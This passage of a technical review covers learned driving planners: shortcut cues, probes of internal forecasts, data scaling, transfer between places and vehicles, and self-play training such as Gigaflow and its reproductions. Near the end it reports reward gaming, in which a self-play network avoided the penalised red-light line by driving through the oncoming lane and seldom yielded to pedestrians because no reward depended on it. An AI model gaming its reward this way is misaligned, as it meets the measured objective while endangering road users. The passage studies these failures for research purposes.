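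Route instructions can also provide a shortcut. Some planners receive target points, coordinates along the intended route that normally lie in the middle of a lane. Steering straight towards the next point brings a drifting car back into its lane, so a model can appear to have learned lane keeping without using the lane. Moving the target point without changing the road would expose this, because a model that relies on the shortcut would follow the point across a kerb. The shortcut would also cause problems on a bend when the next point is far away, because the straight line to it cuts the corner.

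All of these cues are surface regularities that help a model predict the recorded traffic. Training on more data will not necessarily stop the model from relying on them, because more recordings of ordinary driving also contain more examples in which the cues give the right prediction.

### Forecasts inside the planner

To avoid a collision, a planner needs some forecast of where other vehicles will go. Jeon and colleagues looked for such forecasts inside small driving models trained on up to 80,000 recorded scenes. They divided the area around the car into 64 squares and trained linear probes to predict which square another vehicle would occupy one to four seconds later. For comparison, they trained the same kind of probe on the models' raw input.

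A linear probe predicted other vehicles' future positions better from the imitation model's internal activity than from the raw input, and this advantage grew until the training set reached about 10,000 scenes. Most of the gain was for vehicles that drove straight ahead or made other ordinary movements, and it was much smaller for turning and reversing vehicles. Even the probe's best score was below 0.1 on a scale where 1 is perfect and rarely occupied squares count as much as frequently occupied ones. The model had therefore learned something about where other vehicles would be, but little that a linear probe could extract.

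Driving performance levelled off at a similar point. The share of simulated drives with a vehicle collision fell from 18% after training on 100 scenes to 7% after 10,000, and stayed at 6% to 7% with up to eight times as many scenes. Reinforcement learning in simulation reduced the share to about 2% using only 10,000 scenes.

One test suggests that the models partly misused information about other vehicles. When the researchers removed all other vehicles from the simulation, the car left the road more often, although an empty road should be easier to drive on. Deleting irrelevant road users had also changed the forecasts in *Causal Agents*. Jeon and colleagues suspect that the recordings contained too few scenes with a single car. The effect was smaller in models trained on more data, which fits this explanation if the larger datasets contained more such scenes.

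Before a crash, the probes' signal for the vehicle that the car was about to hit stayed weak until roughly the last second, which is usually too late to avoid the collision. Training on more scenes had taught the imitation model to attend less to distant vehicles, but it still did not clearly distinguish nearby vehicles that were approaching from those moving away.

To test whether the forecasts affect the plan, the researchers changed the activity that represented another vehicle until it indicated a different future position, then used a second probe to read the car's own plan. The plan changed in 36 of 59 cases for the imitation model, 37 of 58 for the model trained by reinforcement learning, and 40 of 64 for SMART, a more advanced forecasting model. As with the edited boards in Othello-GPT, this is evidence that the later computation uses what the first probe reads.

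Jeon and colleagues also conclude that correcting a wrong forecast leads to a safer plan, but this claim has less support. Only 34 of the 181 cases involved a correction, while the others placed a vehicle in the car's path to see whether the plan would avoid it. The study also looked only at a plan decoded by a probe, and did not test whether the car would have been safe if it had driven on. Still, the results make it hard to argue that these planners ignore other vehicles. They seem to make partial forecasts, which work best for common movements and often come too late in the cases where they matter most.

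### Current remedies

ChauffeurNet's artificial mistakes still directly address compounding error, but they are hard to produce for camera-based models. Moving a car half a metre in a video requires generating the images its cameras would have recorded from there, whereas on a map it only requires shifting a box. Naumann and colleagues recommend letting the model drive until it gets into trouble, generating a path back to the lane and adding that path to the training data. This method, called DAgger, collects the situations that the model itself creates. They also recommend closed-loop training, in which the model learns from the consequences of its actions. Self-play is a form of closed-loop training that needs no human recordings.

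Another approach is to change what the model predicts. In *DriveVLA-W0*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2025) worked with vision-language-action models, which start from a large model of pictures and text and learn to output a driving path. These models have billions of parameters, but a path consists of only a few numbers, so they learn little from each example. When trained on paths alone, they sometimes did worse than much smaller models designed for driving.

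The researchers therefore trained the models to predict camera images as well as the path. To predict the next image, a model has to account for how other vehicles move and how the view changes as the car turns, whether or not any of this affects the driver's next move. They report that, on a dataset of 70 million video frames, additional data helped more when the models also predicted images. This fits the results on artificial grammars, where the choice of what to predict strongly affected how much data a model needed to find the hidden structure.

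Predicting images also has a drawback: much of an image is irrelevant to driving, and a model can lower its loss by getting the road texture or the clouds right. Li, Shang and colleagues used 100 difficult scenes to test the models trained on the large dataset, measuring collisions and distance from the recorded path over three seconds. The improvement is encouraging, but a long drive would be a harder test because errors can accumulate.

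### What the curves say about driving data

The scaling curves average over all recorded driving, most of which is routine. In the dataset used by Naumann and colleagues, the car was keeping to its lane 91.8% of the time, turning 5.2% and changing lanes 3%. For a model trained on all 8,192 hours, the average error in the car's predicted position after three seconds was 0.88 metres for lane keeping, 1.54 for lane changes and 1.73 for turns. The overall average of 0.91 metres therefore almost entirely reflected lane keeping. Adding two side cameras to a model trained on 512 hours reduced its errors on turns and lane changes by 4% to 5% but hardly changed its error on lane keeping.

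Reducing the average error further would take much more data. From the curve for their smaller network, Naumann and colleagues estimate that lowering the error by 1% would take about 4,000 more hours of driving, 3% would take 29,000 and 5% would take 273,000. Their formulas had tended to underestimate the data needed, so the real figures could be higher. But the limit was partly due to the network, since a larger one needed only about 3,000 hours to match what the smaller one had achieved with 8,192. The reduction in data was greatest for lane changes, at 78%. The smaller network had evidently failed to capture some of the structure in the recordings, particularly in the less common manoeuvres.

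Zheng and colleagues tested directly whether rare recordings are more useful than common ones. They sorted their data into 23 types of situation, chose two that the model handled badly, and increased the number of examples of those two types while keeping the total at two million examples.

| Situation | Training examples | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Changing lanes towards a side road | 4,972 | 0.788 |
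| | 7,218 | 0.711 |
| | 21,836 | 0.529 |
| Joining a main road or highway from a side road | 643 | 0.786 |
| | 1,485 | 0.653 |
| | 2,569 | 0.593 |

Adding about 17,000 examples of the first situation lowered the model's error there by a third. If that error followed the general curve for the whole dataset, achieving the same reduction with ordinary driving would mean increasing the dataset from two million examples to about 17 million. That is several hundred times as many added examples, though the comparison is rough because the curve describes an average over all situations. The result also shows that the model had failed to learn this manoeuvre because it had too few examples, not because of its design.

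Models can learn to predict some rare situations without recordings of them. In another experiment, Zheng and colleagues removed all examples of steering around an obstacle at highway speed and of waiting to turn from the training data. A model trained on 50,000 examples of the other 21 types of situation predicted both poorly compared with similar situations. The gap narrowed quickly as the number of examples grew to two million, and the error for the highway obstacle fell below that for some situations in the training data. The researchers argue that the model combined two skills it had learned separately, driving fast and steering around obstacles at low speed.

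Such combinations fit the local-rules answer at least as well as the recovery answer, since both situations break down into familiar parts. The test was also open-loop, so it shows that the model could predict the manoeuvres, but not that it could carry them out. More data from ordinary driving can prepare a model for an unusual combination of common elements, but it adds little about events whose elements are themselves rare, such as the van rolling backwards down a hill. In the recordings that Jeon and colleagues used, fewer than 1% of vehicle paths involved reversing.

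## Driving in new cities, vehicles and simulators

A driving model can fail in a new city because the streets are different, but also because the vehicle steers differently, the cameras sit elsewhere, or other drivers behave in unfamiliar ways. A trip that changes all of these at once cannot show which of them mattered. A fair test changes one and holds the others fixed:

| What changes | What the test should hold fixed | What it should report |
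|---|---|---|
| Place | Vehicle, sensors, amount of training data | Number of training places and distance to the nearest |
| Vehicle | Place, sensors, task | How size, steering and brakes differ, and whether the model receives this information |
| Sensors | Routes and planner | How much data from the new sensors the model needed |
| Simulation to recorded or real traffic | The trained model | Whether other road users react, and whether the model has to recognise them itself |

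### More places or more hours

One study of new places came close to this standard, but with small pavement robots instead of cars. *Data Scaling for Navigation in Unknown Environments* (Suomela, Takahata and colleagues, 2026) used recordings from an online game in which players steer real robots over the internet, which came to 4,565 hours of driving from 161 locations in 35 countries after cleaning. The researchers trained networks to copy the players' commands from one camera image and the rough distance and direction to a goal, without a map. They removed all training data from within 95 km of the test sites. The networks then drove the same type of robot for 125 km in China, Kenya, Mauritius and Botswana.

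To separate the effect of variety from that of volume, they trained 21 networks on different numbers of locations and different numbers of hours per location. With the total fixed at 128 hours, the failure rate fell roughly as n^(−0.229), where n is the number of locations. Doubling n removes about 15% of failures, and halving the failures takes about 21 times as many locations. With the number of locations fixed, adding more hours from each made almost no difference, and the benefit seemed to stop by two hours per location.

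Part of this contrast probably comes from how the players collected the data. Each robot stayed near its base, where players mostly repeated the same route, so extra hours from one location showed the same pavement at other times of day. A fleet of cars that spends more hours in a city also reaches new streets, so a second year of driving in San Francisco could still be useful.

Suomela and colleagues also tested whether a network still benefits from local data:

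| Training data | Interventions per 100 m | Distance before first failure |
|---|---|---|
| 153 other locations | 0.86 | 64 m |
| The same, plus 25 hours from each test site | 0.67 | 123 m |
| 25 hours from the test site only | 1.86 | 39 m |

They emphasise that the first two networks had similar success rates on short segments of the routes. But local data nearly doubled the distance before the first failure, which matters more for a vehicle that has to complete a journey. At three of the four sites, the local data included the test route, so some of this gain could come from memorisation.

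The networks trained only on local data clearly memorised their training routes and tended to repeat them regardless of the goal. In Wuhan, where the test route passes the same spot several times with different goals, the network often took the wrong branch. The scenery was a good predictor of the next turn only while the goal stayed the same.

Even with data from a variety of places, networks trained in the ordinary way drove straight ahead unless they were about to hit something, because most of the recordings show driving straight. The researchers had to give turning examples up to ten times the weight. They also caution that four test sites are few, and suggest repeating the experiment with about ten times as many.

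### Learning to drive without recordings

Another way to find out what recordings contribute is to leave them out. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, trained a driving network entirely in a simulator called Gigaflow, without any human driving data. It works like this:

1. The simulator places up to 150 road users at random on one of eight artificial maps and gives each a destination.
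2. Each road user receives the positions of nearby lanes, road edges, traffic lights and stop lines, and the position, size and speed of its neighbours. It does not receive their destinations.
3. One network chooses the actions of all of them, whether they are cars, lorries, cyclists or pedestrians.
4. Each road user earns a reward for reaching its goal and for staying aligned with its lane. It loses reward for collisions, running red lights or stop signs, and harsh acceleration.
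5. Training makes an action more probable if it led to more reward than a second network had predicted, and less probable if it led to less.

The weights of the reward terms vary randomly between road users. Some drive cautiously, others tend to run red lights, and a few will drive against traffic. Each road user receives its own weights but not those of the others, so the network has to learn to cope with neighbours without being given their driving styles.

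A full training run covers 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, and takes less than ten days on a single machine with eight graphics processors. At the quoted cost of under $5 per million km, the run costs less than $8,000. The maps contain only 136 km of road in total, but the simulator randomly stretches, skews and mirrors them.

Self-play also produces mostly routine driving once the network is competent. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues therefore discard up to 80% of the experience, keeping the moments when an action turned out clearly better or worse than predicted. Someone training on recordings can also discard routine examples, but cannot generate new rare ones.

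Some skills took a lot of training. In one test, an obstruction forces several highway lanes to merge into one. After 3 million km of training, cars in the far lane sometimes merged, and after 90 million km all cars did so reliably. Merging three flows of traffic without traffic lights became reliable only by the end of the run.

The researchers also altered the behaviour of individual vehicles. When a neighbouring car cut in instead of holding its course, the trained car changed lanes, and when a car stopped unexpectedly in the road, the trained car drove round it. These responses are hard to explain by a rule that only continues the current motion.

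### How strong are the benchmark results?

Without further training, the Gigaflow network beat the previous best systems on the CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax benchmarks. CARLA is an artificial world with hand-designed hazards, while nuPlan and Waymax rebuild short scenes from recorded traffic. In nuPlan, the network had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenes, and the researchers judged none of them to be its fault. In Waymax, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes, and the researchers considered five of those collisions avoidable and its fault.

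Gigaflow's training maps are variants of CARLA's maps, so CARLA mainly tests how the network handles new traffic and hazards. The nuPlan and Waymax maps come from real cities, so they are a better test of how it handles new places.

In the researchers' nuPlan and Waymax tests, a formula called the Intelligent Driver Model controlled the other cars, setting each one's acceleration mainly from its speed and its gap to the car in front. Human drivers supplied those cars' starting positions and, in Waymax, their paths, but did not react to the network's driving. The researchers' description of the recorded scenes as driving among human drivers is therefore only partly true.

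A high nuPlan score is also possible without learning. PDM-Closed, a planner with hand-written rules, scores 92.1 out of 100, compared with 93.8 for Gigaflow.

In the study, the network averaged more than 3 million km between incidents, compared with the researchers' human reference of one crash per 829,000 km. But they tested it in their own simulator, where every other road user was a copy of the same network, set to drive safely. On real roads, a driver encounters people who make different mistakes.

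### Reproductions and extensions

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), a small team in Estonia, describe their attempt to build a system like Gigaflow for the streets of Tartu. It performed much worse than Gigaflow. On one set of CARLA routes, a network similar in design to Gigaflow's scored 30 out of 100 and a transformer scored 29, while Gigaflow had scored 93. In Waymax, the transformer collided in 2.2% of scenes, compared with 0.43% for Gigaflow.

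This does not refute the original result, because the researchers' networks had about a tenth as many parameters as the original ones, and their transformer trained on 57 years of simulated driving instead of 9,500. The map may have mattered too, because the cars sometimes stopped halfway through tight turns in CARLA, and the researchers suspect these turns were unlike those in Tartu.

*TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026), a paper mainly from the simulation company Applied Intuition, uses road maps from recorded datasets but no human trajectories. It fills the maps with invented traffic, roadworks, crashed vehicles and jaywalkers. The network trained on these scenes scored 94.2 on nuPlan and 70.9 on InterPlan, a benchmark of unusual situations on which PDM-Closed drops to 42. That drop shows that PDM-Closed's hand-written rules had been tuned to ordinary traffic. But Wu and colleagues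 acknowledge that InterPlan's scenes, which also include roadworks, accidents and jaywalkers, resemble those the network was trained on.

They also tested transfer between places directly, by training separate networks on maps from different datasets and cities with the same method and testing every network on each target. Scores for safety and realism depended on the target but hardly at all on the source of the training maps. Each comparison used only about 100 scenes, so small drops in performance in a new city could have gone unnoticed.

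Networks trained this way could drive on the left without explicit instruction. The simulator stores the direction of each lane and penalises driving against it, so a network that has learned to follow lane directions will drive on whichever side they indicate.

Two other projects moved from simplified worlds to camera images. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) first trains a driver by self-play on positions and speeds, then uses it to teach a second network that receives rendered pictures of coloured boxes and lines. *DriveZero* (2026), from a team at the carmaker Xiaomi, trains a teacher by trial and error in scenes rebuilt from nuPlan, then trains a camera-based network to copy the teacher's paths.

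These systems all avoid copying human drivers, but they make very different use of recordings:

| Study | What it takes from recorded driving | Who learns during simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Cusumano-Towner and colleagues | Nothing | All moving road users |
| Sisask and colleagues | Nothing, but uses a detailed map of Tartu | All moving vehicles |
| Wu and colleagues | Road maps | Many road users, alongside others that follow rules |
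| Rowe and colleagues | Starting scenes, pedestrians' and cyclists' movements, traffic lights, camera images | All moving vehicles |
| *DriveZero* | Scenes, goals, some traffic movements, camera images | By default, only the test car |

*DriveZero* depends the most on human data. During training, the car's goals are positions that the human driver later reached, so the recordings still show where a sensible driver would go. Optional self-play brought little benefit on the nuPlan benchmark. The team attributes this to nuPlan's formula-driven traffic, which does not reward natural interaction.

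The camera-based network matched the human driver's score of 94.8 on another benchmark, NAVSIM, and reached 95.3 with additional simulated scenes. The human driver had perfect marks for avoiding collisions and staying on the road, and lost points mainly for making less progress along the route. The network beat the human score by progressing faster while staying almost as safe by the benchmark's measures.

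### New vehicles and new sensors

The evidence favours training driving networks on many slightly different vehicles. Sisask and colleagues multiplied every steering and acceleration command by a hidden factor between 0.9 and 1.1, which varied from vehicle to vehicle. Networks trained without this variation made no meaningful progress in CARLA, where vehicles respond differently, because they steered too much or too little. They had apparently learned to rely on the single exact response they were trained with.

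Gigaflow instead gives the network each vehicle's size and handling. When Cusumano-Towner and colleagues changed only these inputs, the network adapted its driving to the vehicle. A narrow vehicle squeezed past an obstacle, a compact one made a U-turn, and a larger one made a three-point turn. These vehicles all fell within the range used in training, so the test does not show how the network would drive an articulated lorry, whose trailer cuts the corner.

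New sensors caused more trouble. Rowe and colleagues had a network that drove well on rendered boxes, and wanted it to drive from real camera images. They paired real images with renderings of the same scenes and trained only the part of the network that processes images, so that both produced similar internal activity. The part that plans the path stayed fixed. They tested the result in HUGSIM, a realistic simulator rebuilt from camera recordings:

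| Training in the box world | Adaptation to camera images | HUGSIM score |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | Matched internal activity, fixed planner | 33.2 |
| Self-play | Fixed planner only | 18.5 |
| Self-play | Neither | 15.8 |
| Copying only | Matched internal activity, fixed planner | 18.6 |

The first and last rows show that how the model learned to drive mattered even when the adaptation was identical. The first three show that driving well in one visual environment helps little in another until the model maps the new images to the same internal description of the scene. This supports treating perception and driving as separate transfer problems, although even the best of these scores is low out of a possible 100.

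In the hardest HUGSIM scenes, a stronger version of the self-play network scored 21.6, while a network that had copied human drivers scored 32.5. The researchers found that the copying network drove fast enough to escape vehicles that were trying to hit it, while the self-play network gave way and got stuck. Across all scenes, the self-play network's collisions happened at an average of 1.95 metres per second, compared with 5.27 for the copying network, so its lower score partly reflected safer driving.

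### What driving without recordings implies

If a network can learn to merge, overtake and give way without any recorded human driving, it must get much of the structure it needs from the shape of the roads, the way vehicles move, and the goals of other road users, who mostly want to avoid a crash. Recorded traffic reflects the same things because human drivers face the same problem. This would explain why regularities learned in one city often hold in another.

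The inference is about where the structure lies and does not show what a model trained on recordings has learned, since such a model could still forecast braking with a collection of local rules. A model trained through self-play could also use local rules, because rewards, like prediction errors, depend only on the results.

Building the simulator also takes human knowledge. People drew the lanes and decided which actions to reward, and experiments in Tartu show how much depends on these choices. Sisask and colleagues did not penalise crossing a stop line, because most stop lines in Tartu mean "give way" and a car should stop there only if it has to yield. They set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and one on a side road with a stop line. No cars collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of cases, although the other car should have. Hiding the stop lines changed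 the outcome of only one encounter.

The network had therefore learned that one car must give way, which follows from both drivers' wish to avoid a crash, but not the convention that decides which car. Any fixed rule about who gives way would prevent the crash, so nothing in the roads or the physics favours the rule in the traffic code. A network could learn that rule from recordings of human driving or from a reward that enforces it.

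Rewards can also produce shortcuts. The simulator represented a red light as a line across the lane entering the junction and penalised the car for crossing it. In 16% of the 110 red-light violations the researchers inspected, the car had driven round the line through the oncoming lane. The network stopped for pedestrians waiting at a crossing in only 39% of cases, since no reward depended on letting them cross.

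Local customs are a related gap. According to *SPACeR* (2025), self-play drivers may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with people. A benchmark that compares simulated traffic with recordings gives some idea of the difference. Wu and colleagues report how far the closest of several simulated futures was, on average, from what vehicles really did:

| Use of human recordings | Average distance from the recorded path |
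|---|---|
| Earlier self-play, with no human trajectories as training targets | 12.7 m |
| TerraZero, none apart from maps | 6.1 m |
| *SPACeR*, self-play guided by a model trained on recordings | 4.1 m |
| CAT-K, direct training on recordings | 1.5 m |

Some of this distance arises because the human drivers' destinations are unknown. A car that turns left where the human went straight counts as far away, however naturally it drives. But *SPACeR* was also clearly more realistic than TerraZero for pedestrians and cyclists, whose movements depend much less on lane markings. On an earlier version of the benchmark, Gigaflow scored 0.62 for realism, which its makers describe as surprisingly human-like. Real recordings scored 0.72, but road users that never moved scored 0.50.

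Self-play on boxes and lines supplies no visual variety. Rowe and colleagues note that their simulator cannot represent weather, lighting, debris or unusual obstacles. *DriveZero* gets this variety by training its perception network separately on large collections of ordinary and driving images.

### Company claims about new cities and vehicles

Companies have described much larger transfers than these experiments cover. The British developer Wayve reports driving in many cities, and the Canadian developer Waabi says it moved its system from one truck model to another without retraining. *DriveZero* states that Xiaomi's team uses the self-play version for real-world deployment, because traffic that replays recordings or follows formulas does not respond as real drivers do. These are the companies' own accounts, and none is a controlled comparison.

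To judge such a claim, an outsider would need to know the distance driven, the number of interventions and failures, and how the company chose the routes. The distance matters because serious failures are rare. If a vehicle has no crashes in n km, the highest crash rate consistent with that result, at 95% confidence, is about 3/n per km. Driving 100 km in each of 100 new cities without a crash would therefore rule out only rates above about one crash per 3,300 km. Showing that a system crashes no more often than the human figure of one per 829,000 km would take about 2.5 million km without a crash.

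Interventions are more frequent and so easier to measure, but the count depends on the definition. Suomela and colleagues did not count interventions to let vehicles pass, which is reasonable for a pavement robot. For a car in a new city, such interventions would be some of the most informative. Route choice can matter just as much, since their robots did much better at some sites than at others.

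Saying that a system can drive a new vehicle "without retraining" can also mean several things. The original training may have covered a range of trucks, as in Gigaflow, or engineers may have adjusted the controller that turns a planned path into steering. Both approaches would be useful, but neither would show that a network trained on one truck had learned how trucks in general move.

Other developers are more cautious about relying on what a single model has learned. Waymo says that end-to-end models, which go directly from sensor data to driving, are not enough on their own to guarantee safety at scale. Sisask and colleagues trained on the map of Tartu because they want to drive there, and they recommend adding explicit rewards or human examples for rules that did not emerge by themselves. They consider their networks' collision and off-road rates still too high for real traffic.
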